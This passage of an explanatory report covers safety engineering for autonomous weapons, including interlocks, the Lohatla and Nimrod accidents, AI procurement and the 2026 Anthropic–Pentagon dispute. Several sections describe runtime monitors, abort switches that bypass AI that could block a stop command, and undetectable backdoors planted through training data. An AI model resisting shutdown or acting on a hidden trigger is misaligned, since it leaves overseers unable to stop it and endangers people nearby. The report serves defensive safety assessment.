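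The drone should need at least two messages before it can fire, one to arm and one to fire. The controller should have to send each with a separate action, and the drone should check that they arrived in the right order. Each weapon should respond only to messages that contain its own identifier, so that an order meant for one drone cannot fire another. Both guides add that "both messages should not originate within" the launching platform. This could mean that neither message may come from the drone, or only that at least one must come from outside, and the 2021 guide repeats the wording without clarifying it. On either reading, a drone that arms and fires entirely on its own breaks the precept, unless the crew's consent at launch counts as one of the messages.

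Afterwards the drone has to become safe again. The Department of Defense gives the example of a drone that loses its radio link just after receiving an order to fire. When the link returns, the drone and its weapon should go to the state the crew expect. Safety-related commands should also expire after a limited time, so that an old order cannot take effect late. If a missile fails to leave its rack, the deck crew need a way to make both safe when the drone lands.

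### What fuzes teach about independence

The idea of separate safeguards is much older than drones. A fuze sets off a warhead and must also keep it from going off early. According to conference slides from NDIA (2024), an American defence industry association, fuzes of the First World War and earlier mostly relied on one safety mechanism, and their warheads were prone to going off unintentionally. The Second World War brought a requirement for two independent environments, meaning two physical conditions that the fuze must sense before it arms. A shell being fired, for example, undergoes a violent jolt and then spins rapidly. Dropping a crate of shells off a lorry may reproduce the jolt but not the spin.

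Other slides from NDIA define safety features as "independent" if the failure or subversion of one does not affect the other. The features must also sense different environments, and the slides specifically rule out pairing velocity with acceleration. Anything that accelerates a shell also changes its velocity, so one accident could satisfy both conditions.

The US Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-1316E*, its fuze standard until a newer edition replaced it in 2017, allowed the safety system to fail in no more than one fuze in a million before anyone deliberately started the arming sequence. For a shell that had started arming but was still in the barrel, the limit was one in 10,000.

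This approach is harder to apply to small drones. A bomb dropped from a hovering quadcopter gets no launch jolt and may not spin, so its designers have fewer physical signals to work with. The Defense Standardization Program (2026), a Pentagon office, points designers to separate guidelines for fuzes that people control remotely. It also cites a July 2025 memo that requires weapons boards to respond within 30 days to requests to arm small drones. The boards can refuse, but a month is a short time to judge whether two safeguards on a cheap new drone are independent.

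The 2021 guide applies the same principle to whole systems. A weapon should have at least two independent safety features, each able to prevent a launch or shot by itself.

### Why three interlocks are rarely a billion to one

Suppose the drone's missile has three interlocks, and each fails on one mission in 1,000. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail on the same mission is

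$$0.001 \times 0.001 \times 0.001 = 10^{-9},$$

or one in a billion. A fleet that flies 10,000 missions a year could expect this to happen once in 100,000 years.

Now suppose that 5 percent of each interlock's failures have a cause that disables the other two as well. Perhaps all three draw on the same power supply, or the same tired technician fitted them. Let $p$ be the failure rate of one interlock and $\beta$ the share of failures with a common cause. The chance of losing all three is then roughly

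$$\beta p + \big((1-\beta)\,p\big)^3 \approx 0.05 \times 0.001 = 0.00005,$$

or 1 in 20,000. The same fleet would lose all three interlocks about once every two years. The missile would still need a fire signal before it launched, but nothing would be left to stop one.

The cubed term is negligible. A fourth interlock with the same weakness would leave the probability that they all fail at about 1 in 20,000, whereas reducing the shared failures from 5 percent to 1 percent would lower it to 1 in 100,000. Engineers who want a safer missile should therefore usually spend their money on making the interlocks different from one another. $\beta$ is hard to measure because shared failures are rare, so a claim of one in a billion depends almost entirely on assuming there are no shared causes.

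The 2021 guide includes several precautions against common-cause failures. Software should keep safety data in more than one area of memory and compare the copies before using them. The abort command may need a separate pathway to the drone, so that the fault that makes the drone malfunction does not also block the command. SAE International's *Considerations for Safe Store Operation on Manned and Unmanned Vehicles* (2017) applies weapon safety principles from crewed aircraft to armed unmanned systems, and treats the same concepts as valid on land and at sea. But the Department of Defense warns that a drone has no pilot on board to notice and prevent some failures, so its designers have to add redundant protection against them.

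### The Lohatla accident

On 12 October 2007, an anti-aircraft gun killed nine South African soldiers and injured 15 at the army's training centre at Lohatla, in the Northern Cape. Lekota (2007), then defence minister, gave parliament the official account in *M Lekota on accident during operation Seboka*. Eight twin-barrelled 35-millimetre guns stood 20 metres apart, all facing the same way, to fire at ground targets. The gun on the far right jammed, and technicians repaired it while the others kept firing. When its crew resumed, the gun swung all the way to the left and fired along the line of guns.

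The crews were using manual mode that day, in which they aim the gun and clamp the barrels in position. Nobody had set the gun to choose a target. Its computerised safety limits, which keep the barrels within boundaries that the crew set in advance, applied only in electric mode, so the crews relied on the clamp to restrict the barrels' movement. Lekota said it was normal drill to repair one gun while the others fired. Under the American precepts, the crew should have treated the repaired gun as unsafe until someone had verified its state.

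A board of inquiry led by a retired general blamed a mechanical failure. Semono (2008), in *Lekota*, reported the minister's announcement of the findings. The connection between the lever that selects hand operation and the gearbox that turns the gun had broken. Ten of the army's 48 guns of this type had sheared pins. A pin had also failed on a similar gun in another country, but the manufacturer had not told South Africa or explained how to correct the fault or what maintenance the part needed. The board recommended a redesign and new tests before the army accepted the guns again. Army Technology called the fault a design flaw in its report on a later order for spare parts.

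The number of sheared pins makes this a clear example of a common cause. Eight guns picked at random from the army's 48 would have had about an 87 percent chance of including at least one with a sheared pin. Two days earlier, another battery had fired at least 500 rounds from each of eight guns without trouble, so ordinary use had not revealed the danger. A sheared pin also seems not to have been enough to cause a disaster by itself, since so many guns had one. For soldiers to die, the gun also had to be able to turn out of its arc and fire while pointing at the next crew.

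That second part remains in dispute. Engelbrecht (2008) reports in *Software acquitted* that the inquiry and a separate police investigation cleared both the software and the people involved. Richard Young, the head of a defence electronics company, was nevertheless sure there had been negligence. He said the available information suggested that the gun had no end-stops, which are physical barriers at the edges of the arc. According to Young, they would have stopped the swing and cut off the gun's electrical and hydraulic systems.

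Young had made broader claims to ITWeb before the inquiry reported. Young's company had worked on two upgrade programmes for the air-defence artillery in the 1990s, and Young recalled seeing a gun go out of control several times during firing trials. Staff rigged a rope between two steel poles to hold it, and the gun knocked the poles down. Young had also heard that the manufacturer had warned against fully automatic control of the gun. These are one person's recollections, the warning is second-hand, and the inquiry rejected a software cause. But the question about the end-stops is a good one whatever made the gun turn, because the findings the minister announced identify the part that broke but do not explain why nothing else stopped the gun.

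The full report might settle this, but in January 2008 the minister's spokesperson told reporters that the government was unlikely to release all of it (Mail & Guardian, *Row brews over Lohatla shooting report*, 2008). The opposition politician Pieter Groenewald was still asking for it under a later minister, according to Politicsweb's *RELEASE LOHATLHA REPORT*. He wanted to know why the gun's static safety pins, which are supposed to limit its firing area, had not done so.

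Even the number of shots is uncertain, although many people were watching the gun. *9 killed in army horror* (Hosken, Schmidt and du Plessis, 2007) described hundreds of shells. Lekota told parliament that one barrel had fired 15 to 20 rounds in under a second, and Engelbrecht later gave a figure of eight shells in two seconds. The designers of an unmanned weapon therefore have good reason to record every command and change of state.

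### Lost links and tampering

A drone's crew may be far away when something goes wrong, so its designers have to decide in advance what it will do without them. If the drone unexpectedly loses contact for longer than a set time, it should enter a safe state that the crew or designers chose beforehand. It may still have permission to attack a target that an operator approved earlier, provided the approval has not expired, but it should not pick new targets.

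A default can be badly chosen. The Department of Defense describes an unmanned boat whose steering cable snapped. The boat went into its preset safe state and spun in circles until it ran out of fuel. A remote shut-off switch could have stopped it. A drone with no return point in its navigation software would keep flying until it was out of range. In both examples, the vehicle could have hit somebody even with its weapon fully disabled.

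A default of holding fire also gives the enemy a reason to jam the drone's radio link, because jamming protects every target that nobody has approved yet. This may be acceptable in a busy strait, but it puts pressure on commanders to approve more targets before launch, or to approve them for longer. Either would weaken the protection that the expiry time is supposed to give.

Besides jamming the drone, an enemy might try to send it false orders or physically alter it. The drone should take orders from only one authorised controller at a time, reject any order that is not valid in its current mode, and alert the operator when it rejects one. It should also detect tampering with critical parts such as the engine and the weapon, and be able to abort the mission if it finds any.

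The abort command needs its own protection. The Department of Defense calls it a "back door" that bypasses any AI that might otherwise prevent the operator from stopping the system. An intruder could also use it to switch off a ship's defences during an attack. In one of the department's examples, an abort switch requires two actions in a fixed order to prevent accidental use. Each extra action takes time, though, and the operator of a gun that has locked on to a helicopter may have only seconds to stop it.

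### Keeping learned software away from the trigger

Under the 2021 guide, bomb racks, rocket motor ignition and similar systems "cannot be controlled by AI functionality". The guide also advises against letting AI control the function that fires at a target. But elsewhere it allows software to give consent to fire under preset criteria, and it does not clearly rule out AI in that role.

One way to reconcile these passages is to separate the software that proposes a shot from the controller that releases it. A neural network might identify a drone and send a firing request. A much smaller program, with no learned parts, would then check that the crew had armed the weapon, that the barrel was inside its arc and that the approval was still valid. The network could not fire the weapon if any check failed. But if the small program relies on the network's identification of the object as a drone,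 the network still determines who gets shot. The ban therefore protects much better against accidental firing than against firing at the wrong target.

The main reason for the separation is that people can check a small program thoroughly. A learned function may have no written specification to check it against, and finite testing may not reveal every outcome. Fornoff's 2018 chart of what engineers can verify listed machine learning as "Non-Verifiable". The 2021 version rates artificial intelligence as partially verifiable, which is still far from adequate for a trigger. If the network continues to learn after testing, the earlier results no longer apply to it. The guide therefore recommends that someone validate anything new a system learns that could affect safety before the system acts on it.

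A runtime monitor extends the same idea to the whole mission. It is a simple, separate component that watches a complex one and overrides it when it crosses a limit. The Department of Defense uses as its model an unmanned aircraft standard from the standards organisation ASTM, in which a monitor hands control to a simple recovery function if the complex software misbehaves. For a weapon, the monitor could limit how long the drone searches for targets, how far it goes and how it moves. The monitor compares each plan with the limits before the drone carries it out. In semi-autonomous operation, it sends the plan and the results of the check to a person, who decides whether to go ahead. Fornoff warned that without such separate software, hazards may grow as autonomous functions produce novel solutions.

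Monitors work best on things that are simple to measure, such as time and position. It is far harder to write a simple check that reliably identifies a shape on the radar as a helicopter, which is why the designers used machine learning. The rescue-code interlock avoids this problem by relying on a radio signal, but many of the people and vehicles near a battlefield do not broadcast anything.

The US Air Force has made separation part of how it buys software for its newest aircraft. Smith (2026), in *Air Force Publishes Open Architecture Standards for Mission Systems, Autonomy*, reports that the service released two reference architectures in July 2026. Both separate mission software from safety-critical flight systems, so the service can update the mission software without affecting the aircraft's flight safety. One also defines an interface that lets autonomy software move between types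 of aircraft. Anduril's YFQ-44A, an unmanned combat jet, switched from one company's autonomy software to another's during a single flight.

This is useful for weapons, because a release controller that does not rely on either company's software to be safe can keep its safety argument when the air force replaces one with the other. But the separation that Smith describes protects only the aircraft's ability to fly. An aircraft can remain airworthy while its new software sends requests to fire at the wrong people, so the designers also have to put weapon release behind a separate barrier.

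### What a proof can cover

If the release controller is small enough, engineers can supplement testing with a mathematical proof that its code meets its specification. The proof covers every sequence of messages that the specification allows, not just those tested. For example, they could prove that the controller never sends a fire signal unless it has received a valid arm message followed by a valid fire message.

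The best-known success is seL4, an operating-system kernel with about 8,700 lines of C. In 2009, after roughly 20 person-years of work, researchers in Australia completed a computer-checked proof that this code does what its specification requires. A kernel can isolate programs running on the same computer, and a release controller needs that isolation if it shares hardware with learned software. A later American research programme put seL4 on an unmanned helicopter. Testers given control of one compartment of its computer could not break out and reach the flight controls.

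Such proofs have been rare because they are expensive. AI models can now write long computer-checked proofs, which should make them much cheaper. Engineers do not have to trust the model that wrote a proof, because a separate program checks every step and rejects the proof if any step is wrong. But a proof only verifies that the system meets its specification, so engineers still have to validate the specification themselves. If the specification extends the firing arc 10 degrees too far east, the system can be proved to meet it and still let the gun fire there.

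A proof also relies on assumptions about the hardware. It may show that the controller never fires when the barrel's sensor gives an angle outside the arc, but a loose sensor can give the wrong angle. At Lohatla, a proof of the computerised limits would not have prevented the nine soldiers' deaths, because those limits did not apply in manual mode.

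## Verifying parts, software and AI models made by subcontractors

The South African army bought the guns it used at Lohatla from a manufacturer that had not told it about a failed pin on a similar gun in another country. Most weapons buyers depend on suppliers in this way. A navy buys a gun from a main contractor, which buys the radio receiver from one company and the tracking radar from another. Those companies buy chips and code from firms the navy may never have heard of, and a mistake by any of these suppliers could get someone killed.

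### Requirements go down, evidence comes back

The interlock on the ship's gun blocks fire at aircraft that broadcast a rescue code, and the hazard team allowed it to fail for one helicopter in fifty, or 20 in 1,000. Suppose the main contractor divides up that allowance and passes requirements down to its suppliers, a process engineers call flow-down. It expects 15 helicopters in 1,000 to have a dead transponder, which no gun maker can repair. It allots 3 to the radio receiver and keeps 2 for its own software. The receiver's specification therefore allows it to miss no more than 3 codes in 1,000 within 10 kilometres. The receiver company in turn requires its supplier's chip to work from −40 to 85 °C.

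Each step makes the requirement easier to check but leaves out some of the reason for it. The chip supplier knows about the temperature range but not about the helicopter. If it switches to a cheaper casing that lets in salty air, it has no reason to think that users at sea need to be told.

Evidence should pass in the opposite direction, from the suppliers up to the main contractor. The chip supplier sends a certificate of conformity, a signed statement that the batch meets the specification. The receiver company inspects the chips when they arrive and runs an acceptance test on its finished receivers, which the main contractor may watch or repeat. The contractor then tests the whole gun. Batch and serial numbers link all these records, so an investigator who finds one bad chip can trace every gun that contains chips from the same batch.

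A certificate is only the supplier's claim, and testing a sample can miss many defects. If 5 percent of a large batch of chips are bad, a random sample of 20 will contain no bad chips about 36 percent of the time.

Some suppliers also lie about what they sell. In 2012 the US Senate Armed Services Committee reported about 1,800 cases of suspected counterfeit electronics in the military supply chain, involving more than a million parts. Many were old chips taken from scrapped electronics, sanded down and marked as new. In 2010 the Missile Defense Agency learned that mission computers for its THAAD interceptors contained suspect memory chips. The agency thought that if the chips had failed, the missile probably would have too. American rules now require contractors to buy electronics from the original maker or its authorised dealers where they can, to keep records that trace each part to its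 maker, and to impose the same duties on subcontractors. Old weapons are most at risk because they often need chips that nobody makes any more.

This evidence applies only to the exact items tested. The navy therefore keeps a configuration baseline, the approved record of which parts, software versions and data make up the gun. If the receiver company ships its next batch with new software under the old part number, the test results no longer apply to what is on the ship. The baseline should also cover the tools used to make the software, and contractors' programmers now use AI for much of that work. A legal dispute in 2026, described below, raised the question of whether a ban on one company's AI model would extend to code written with it. According to Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, government lawyers said the designation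 in question would not stop a contractor from using the model to write software for a national security system. An auditor who checked only the finished parts of such a system would not learn that the model had been used.

### Parts that pass separately and fail together

Suppose one company supplies the gun's tracker, which measures where a drone is, and another writes the fire-control software, which aims the gun and checks that the line of fire is clear. The tracker's specification is a position error under 5 metres for targets slower than 100 metres per second. The speed limit is there because each position is 0.05 seconds old when the gun uses it, and a drone crossing at 100 metres per second moves 5 metres in that time.

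The fire-control software holds fire if a boat is within 20 metres of the line of fire. Its designers reached that figure by adding 5 metres for the tracker's error, 10 for the spread of the rounds and 5 for uncertainty about where the boat is.

One day a jet-powered drone crosses at 200 metres per second. The tracker's position is now off by 10 metres, so the gun would need a margin of 25 metres. The software detects a boat 22 metres from the line of fire, treats the line as clear and fires, so a round could hit the boat.

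Neither company has broken its contract. The tracker's maker tested the tracker only up to the speed limit and promised nothing about faster targets. The software company tested its product with simulated tracks that were always accurate to within 5 metres. The software received the drone's speed but never checked it, because no requirement called for this.

Assume-guarantee reasoning can catch this mistake on paper. Each supplier states what its part guarantees and what it assumes. Let $v$ be the target's speed and $e$ the tracker's error. If the allowances for the rounds and the boat hold, the two promises are

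$$v < 100 \text{ m/s} \;\Rightarrow\; e < 5 \text{ m},$$

$$e < 5 \text{ m} \;\Rightarrow\; \text{no round hits a boat}.$$

Together they prove that no round hits a boat when the target is slower than 100 metres per second. To drop that condition, the main contractor has to show either that another part enforces it or that it always holds where the ship will sail, but in this case nobody showed either.

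The software could block firing at faster targets, but that would leave the ship undefended against the most dangerous drones. Alternatively, it could use a margin of $15 + 0.05v$ metres, which is 25 metres for the jet drone, but it would then hold fire more often in crowded water. Both fixes depend on the tracker's speed reading at speeds its maker's guarantee doesn't cover, so the contractor would also need a guarantee that the tracker reliably reports when a target is too fast for it.

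A failure in navigation software reused from the slower Ariane 4 destroyed the first Ariane 5 rocket in 1996, about 40 seconds after launch. A value related to the rocket's horizontal speed grew too large for the space the software allotted to it, and the navigation computer shut down. The backup ran the same software and had already failed in the same way. The inquiry found that the specification for the navigation unit had left out the new rocket's flight path, so the supplier's tests had not covered it.

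*Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics* (Abeywickrama, Wheeler and colleagues, 2025) reports on a 2024 workshop with six regulatory and assurance bodies, including the British regulators for aviation, shipping and nuclear power. Participants wanted a safety case to state its assumptions about the system's capabilities and surroundings. They also found it hard to show that off-the-shelf components are safe, because their conditions of use vary so much. The workshop dealt with inspection robots, which face fewer deliberate attempts to make them fail than weapons do.

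Writing down assumptions helps only with those somebody has noticed. If the chip supplier never considered that its chip might be used at sea, it would not list "no salty air" as an assumption.

### The loss of Nimrod XV230

On 2 September 2006, Royal Air Force Nimrod XV230 caught fire over southern Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in mid-air. All 14 people on board died. The Nimrod was a crewed reconnaissance aircraft and carried no autonomous weapon, but its loss is relevant here because the Ministry of Defence had paid contractors to help write the aircraft's safety case and accepted the result without noticing the danger that killed the crew.

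An independent review by Charles Haddon-Cave, a senior barrister, concluded in October 2009 that fuel had escaped during the refuelling and had probably ignited on a very hot duct near a fuel tank. Three decisions, made for separate purposes over twenty years, had together created that danger. The manufacturer fitted the duct in about 1969, mainly to carry hot air for starting engines. In about 1979 it added a cooling system that used the duct in flight, which kept the duct hot for much longer. In about 1989 it made mid-air refuelling equipment a permanent fitting, which gave fuel a new way to reach the duct.

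The ministry commissioned the safety case to find such hazards, and the work lasted from 2001 to 2005. BAE Systems, by then the aircraft's manufacturer, did the first two phases, and the ministry's Nimrod team did the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser.

BAE left more than 40 percent of the hazards open and more than 30 percent unclassified. Haddon-Cave found that BAE's representatives did not disclose this at the handover meeting in August 2004 and gave the impression that the work was finished. QinetiQ supported the work without properly reading BAE's reports. The ministry's team did not read them carefully either, and it left a fairly junior person to manage the task without enough supervision. An earlier military inquiry had noted that the safety case rated a fuel leak as improbable, although the fleet had about 40 leaks a year.

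Haddon-Cave called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". He blamed much of this on a shared belief that the Nimrod was safe anyway, because it had flown for more than 30 years. People who believed this had little reason to read a long report closely. The three organisations failed for a common cause, as interlocks can when they share a power supply, so they did not provide three independent layers of protection.

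Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but make them short and easy to understand, and he wanted the people who run the aircraft to write them rather than buy them in. He also wanted named individuals to answer for risks to life, which is where much of Britain's present system of duty holders comes from. A buyer can still pay outsiders for analysis, but it needs staff who know enough to notice when the analysis is bad, and such staff are scarcer for AI than they were for aircraft.

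### Buying an AI model

The maker of an AI model often does not know exactly where the model starts to fail, so it cannot specify the model's limits the way a company selling a tracker can specify the speeds at which it works. The buyer usually knows even less. It may not know what training data the supplier used, so it cannot tell whether a model that recognises drones was also trained on rescue helicopters. The supplier may also withhold the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its answers. If the model runs on the supplier's computers, the supplier can update it without notice, and the configuration baseline will then list a version that is no longer running. The supplier's terms of use may also forbid the buyer's intended use.

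How much a buyer can check depends on what access it has negotiated:

| Access | Checks the buyer can run | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Model on the supplier's computers | Tests on the buyer's own secret data; a fixed set of questions every day to detect changes | Whether tomorrow's model will be the one that passed |
| Sealed copy on the buyer's computers | The same tests on a frozen version, with the network disconnected and a digital fingerprint of the file in the baseline | Why the model makes its mistakes |
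| Weights | Automated searches for images that fool the model; study of its internal workings | What the model learned from, and what it never saw |
| Weights and training data | Searches for gaps, wrong labels and planted examples; retraining for comparison | Whether any dangerous errors are left |

For a weapon, a sealed copy of the model seems a sensible minimum. It prevents updates the buyer doesn't know about and lets the weapon work when an enemy is jamming its communications. Whatever access the buyer has to the model, it can put the separate release controller and runtime monitor around it, since neither requires knowledge of how the model works.

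None of these checks is certain to find sabotage. Someone who tampers with the training data can plant a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes the model give a wrong answer. For example, a small painted symbol might make it classify a hostile drone as a gull. In 2022 Shafi Goldwasser and three colleagues proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that a dishonest supplier can plant a backdoor that no practical test of the model's answers will reveal. For some kinds of model, the backdoor stays hidden even from a buyer who has the weights and the training data. A buyer therefore needs reasons to trust the supplier as well as test results, although the proof is not evidence that any supplier has planted such a backdoor.

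### What federal buyers have learned

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal agencies for Congress. Its *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) examined how four agencies bought AI, covering 13 purchases and 44 contracts. Four of the purchases were military, including Maven, software that picks out possible targets in satellite and aerial images for people to assess.

A buyer's requirements can flow down to subcontractors only if the buyer writes them into the main contract. The Pentagon first funded Maven without clear written requirements because it wanted results as quickly as possible. Officials later found that the contracts did not specify enough to hold vendors to their weekly deliverables. They have since been adding performance requirements to follow-on contracts.

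A model for the Federal Emergency Management Agency, which assessed storm and flood damage from aerial images, had trouble telling different types of dwelling apart. Staff also expected it to do worse in regions unlike those in its training images. They told the vendor but did not record these problems, so colleagues elsewhere who used the same contract might never find out. On a different project, the agency saved time by using an existing contract, but then could not require the vendor to do further tests after the award. The agency has since retired both systems. In a weapon, the equivalent of failing to record the problems would be a targeting model with a known weakness that nobody had entered in the hazard log.

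Officials at all the agencies found it hard to decide how to test AI, and staff at the government's standards institute said that well-defined, universal tests do not exist. The White House budget office advises agencies to test models on data that the vendor cannot access and that closely resembles the data the model will receive in use. This advice costs little to follow and is useful because a supplier that has seen the test images can train on them, and a high score then shows little more than that the model has memorised them.

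GAO also found that none of the four agencies systematically recorded what it had learned from buying AI. It recommended that they start, and all four agreed. The 13 purchases are not a representative sample, and much of the evidence comes from what officials told the auditors. Still, progress at the Pentagon looks slow. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) found no department-wide guidance on buying AI, and in September 2025 the department was reportedly still working on a toolkit that would include standard contract clauses for testing and data rights.

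### The Anthropic dispute

In 2026 a dispute over one supplier's terms of use went to court. The Pentagon used Anthropic's AI model Claude for intelligence analysis, operational planning and other work. The contracts banned its use for "lethal autonomous warfare" and for "mass surveillance of Americans", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a blog summary of the later court opinion. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. In late February he gave Anthropic three days to accept the term.

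Anthropic refused. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, its chief executive, Amodei (2026), wrote that frontier AI systems are "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". He did not rule out such weapons permanently, and thought they might prove critical to national defence. He said the company had offered to work with the Pentagon to make the models more reliable, but that the Pentagon had not accepted. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had also dismissed the department's compromise text, saying it had made "virtually no progress".

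The Pentagon said it did not intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. It objected to a supplier having the power to decide. In a memorandum, Under Secretary Emil Michael cited Anthropic's ability to "alter system guardrails and model weights". He also wrote that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad, which made him doubt that the software would keep working when the military needed it. Anthropic suggested that this episode was a misunderstanding and said it had no back door or remote "kill switch". Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, sided with the Pentagon, arguing that a vendor creates operational uncertainty if it keeps control over lawful military uses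 of a critical product.

In March, Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws. In August a federal judge in California struck down one designation as unlawful retaliation for the company's views on AI safety. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported that an appeals court in Washington upheld the other on 25 September by two votes to one. The majority held that the law covers a supplier who could manipulate a product so that it stops working, whatever the motive. On the kill switch, it noted that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version, and that the military cannot keep using an old version forever. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, reading the law as aimed at deliberate subversion, not at a contractor that openly enforces restrictions in its contract.

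By early October the Pentagon had stopped using Claude. This took longer than planned because Claude was built into several systems, according to *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), which cites the BBC. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to agree because it has reversed three major rulings that had favoured the executive since 2018.

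The appeals ruling concerned the Pentagon's power to exclude a supplier, not whether Claude could safely control a weapon. Anthropic's warning about safety resembles the tracker's speed limit, in that the maker tells the buyer which uses it does not vouch for. Deleting the limit from the contract would not make the model more reliable. The Pentagon could reply that a tracker's maker states the limit and leaves the navy to decide whether to exceed it, whereas Anthropic wanted to forbid the use. Anthropic's statement also gives no error rates, so an assessor should treat it as a supplier's opinion, like a certificate of conformity.

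The Pentagon could address part of its fear of interference by keeping a sealed copy of the model on its own computers, which would let it confirm that nobody had changed the model since testing. It still could not rule out that the model would refuse some orders because of its training, and it would have to reconsider that risk with each new version. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that two judges at a hearing in May suggested that AI's unpredictability and the government's distrust of the vendor were reason enough for the supply-risk designation. Other companies' models are unpredictable too, so the Pentagon would need the same tests for any model that replaced Claude, even if it trusted the vendor.

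### Does secrecy prevent verification?

Suppliers have commercial reasons to keep a model's weights and training data secret. They sometimes have security reasons too, because an enemy who obtained the weights could use them to find ways to fool the weapon. Officials at every agency GAO interviewed had trouble settling who should own data and intellectual property. Buyers may still be able to verify a model without access to its weights and training data.

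A navy can measure how often a subcontractor's model mistakes helicopters for drones even if the subcontractor keeps the model's weights secret. But secrecy makes it much harder to find out why the model makes these mistakes, and so to predict them in untested conditions. For example, a model might fail on helicopters seen from below because its training data contains no such pictures. A buyer with access to the data could find that gap, but otherwise might discover the weakness only through an accident.

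One proposal would require suppliers to report problems while protecting their trade secrets. The U.S. Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026), a bill introduced in June 2026, would put this requirement into the Pentagon's contracts with makers of frontier AI models. A supplier would have 72 hours to report theft of weights, a compromised supply chain or poisoned training data, and seven days to report a backdoor or worrying behaviour that it had not previously disclosed, such as deception or unauthorised autonomous action. The Pentagon would have to protect trade secrets in the reports and notify Congress within a week.

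The South African army did not get this kind of warning before Lohatla. But the bill has large gaps for weapons. Its reporting clause binds only companies that supply the Pentagon with a large or general-purpose model designated by the defense secretary. Such a company would have to report incidents with its smaller models too, but a firm that makes only a small target-recognition network for drones could fall outside the clause. A supplier also cannot report a backdoor it has not found, and the clause gives the buyer no right to see weights or training data.

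A buyer could ask for more without making anything public. The contract could guarantee a frozen copy of the model, require notice before any update, and give an independent assessor confidential access to the weights and data. It could also require the supplier to list the conditions it has tested the model in, so that the main contractor can check them against the rest of the weapon. Suppliers may charge more for such terms or refuse them, and a buyer has the most bargaining power before signing.

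The Nimrod safety case failed even though the ministry had access to the evidence. The ministry owned the aircraft, so its engineers could have inspected the duct, and it had BAE's reports, which listed the open hazards. Better access to an AI model will likewise help only if the buyer employs people who have the skill and time to use that access, and who can refuse to sign off the safety case.

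## Writing the rules for when force may be used

A release controller can block a shot only if the shot breaks a written condition. Armies already limit force in their rules of engagement, but they write those rules for people, who can fill the gaps with common sense. To give a weapon the same limits, officers and engineers have to turn them into conditions that software can check against sensor data, a clock or a map.

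### From the law of war to a list of conditions

Rules of engagement start from the law of war, which allows a navy to sink an enemy's armed drone boat but not a fishing boat. Government policy can restrict attacks further, for example by forbidding them outside the country's own waters. The commander's intent adds another limit by stating briefly what the operation is for, such as protecting the ships in a harbour while keeping the port open by day. Military lawyers help to draft the rules, which may be stricter than the law but never looser.

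A sailor can follow an order to fire on boats that are clearly attacking, but an autonomous weapon needs a target profile and other limits, because whoever switches it on does not know exactly what it will attack, where or when. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020) treats this uncertainty as the core problem with autonomous weapons. The report, written for SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), recommends limiting the weapon's targets, effects, and area and time of operation, keeping civilians out of the area, and having people supervise the weapon.

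American designers have used such limits for decades. Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, describes several examples in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021). These weapons compare what they detect with a library of approved targets and do not attack anything that fails to match. CAPTOR, a deep-water mine from 1979, listened only for submarines and ignored surface ships. A crude target profile was enough because no civilians travelled at that depth and the crews of friendly submarines knew where the mines were.

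Limits on area and time are useful because they reduce the number of harmless things a weapon encounters. Suppose that $r$ harmless boats that fit the profile appear per square kilometre per hour. A weapon that watches an area $A$ for a time $T$ will encounter about

$$n = r\,A\,T$$

of them. If $r$ is 0.01, a gun that covers 2 square kilometres of harbour for six hours can expect 0.12 such boats. A drone that patrols 200 square kilometres for a day can expect 48, even if it carries the same sensor and software.

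This risk helped to end LOCAAS, an American weapon that could fly up to 70 miles, search 62 square miles for missile launchers and attack any it found. It passed its tests, but according to Work, defence leaders never fielded it because they thought the risk of unintended engagements was too high, especially in longer or wider searches.

The Department of Defense requires a weapon to end an engagement or ask its operator for input if it cannot stay within the limits that the commander and operator intended, including time, area and any other relevant conditions. Before formal development starts on a weapon that needs senior approval, officials must verify that the design meets this requirement. A weapon can ask for input only if it has a working radio link. Work notes that a link could have solved LOCAAS's problem, but would have cost more and given the enemy something new to attack.

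### A rule set for a harbour

Suppose a navy has warships moored in a harbour that it shares with ferries and fishing boats. An enemy has been attacking at night with drone boats, which are small, fast, uncrewed and full of explosives. The navy puts an automatic gun on the breakwater and closes the port to other traffic from 22:00 to 04:00. Its officers write eight conditions, all of which must be true before each burst:

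| Item | Condition | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Target profile | The boat is 4 to 8 metres long, faster than 25 knots and heading for a moored warship | Commander's intent |
| Identification standard | Radar and camera both identify a drone boat, and the camera has a clear view of an empty deck | Distinction |
| Area | The boat is inside the closed zone, 300 to 1,500 metres from the warships | Policy on civilian traffic |
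| Time window | It is between 22:00 and 04:00 | Policy on civilian traffic |
| Number of engagements | The gun has attacked fewer than four boats since an operator last renewed its permission | Commander's control |
| No-strike list | The boat is not broadcasting a friendly or rescue code, and is over 200 metres from the ferry terminal and the hospital jetty | Law and policy |
| Line of fire | No other vessel is within 50 metres of the line of fire | Precautions |
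| Stop or ask | The operator's link is working and nobody has ordered a stop | Directive 3000.09 |

The software marks each condition true, false or unknown. Let $c_i$ be 1 if condition $i$ is true, 0 if it is false and ½ if it is unknown. The gun may fire only if

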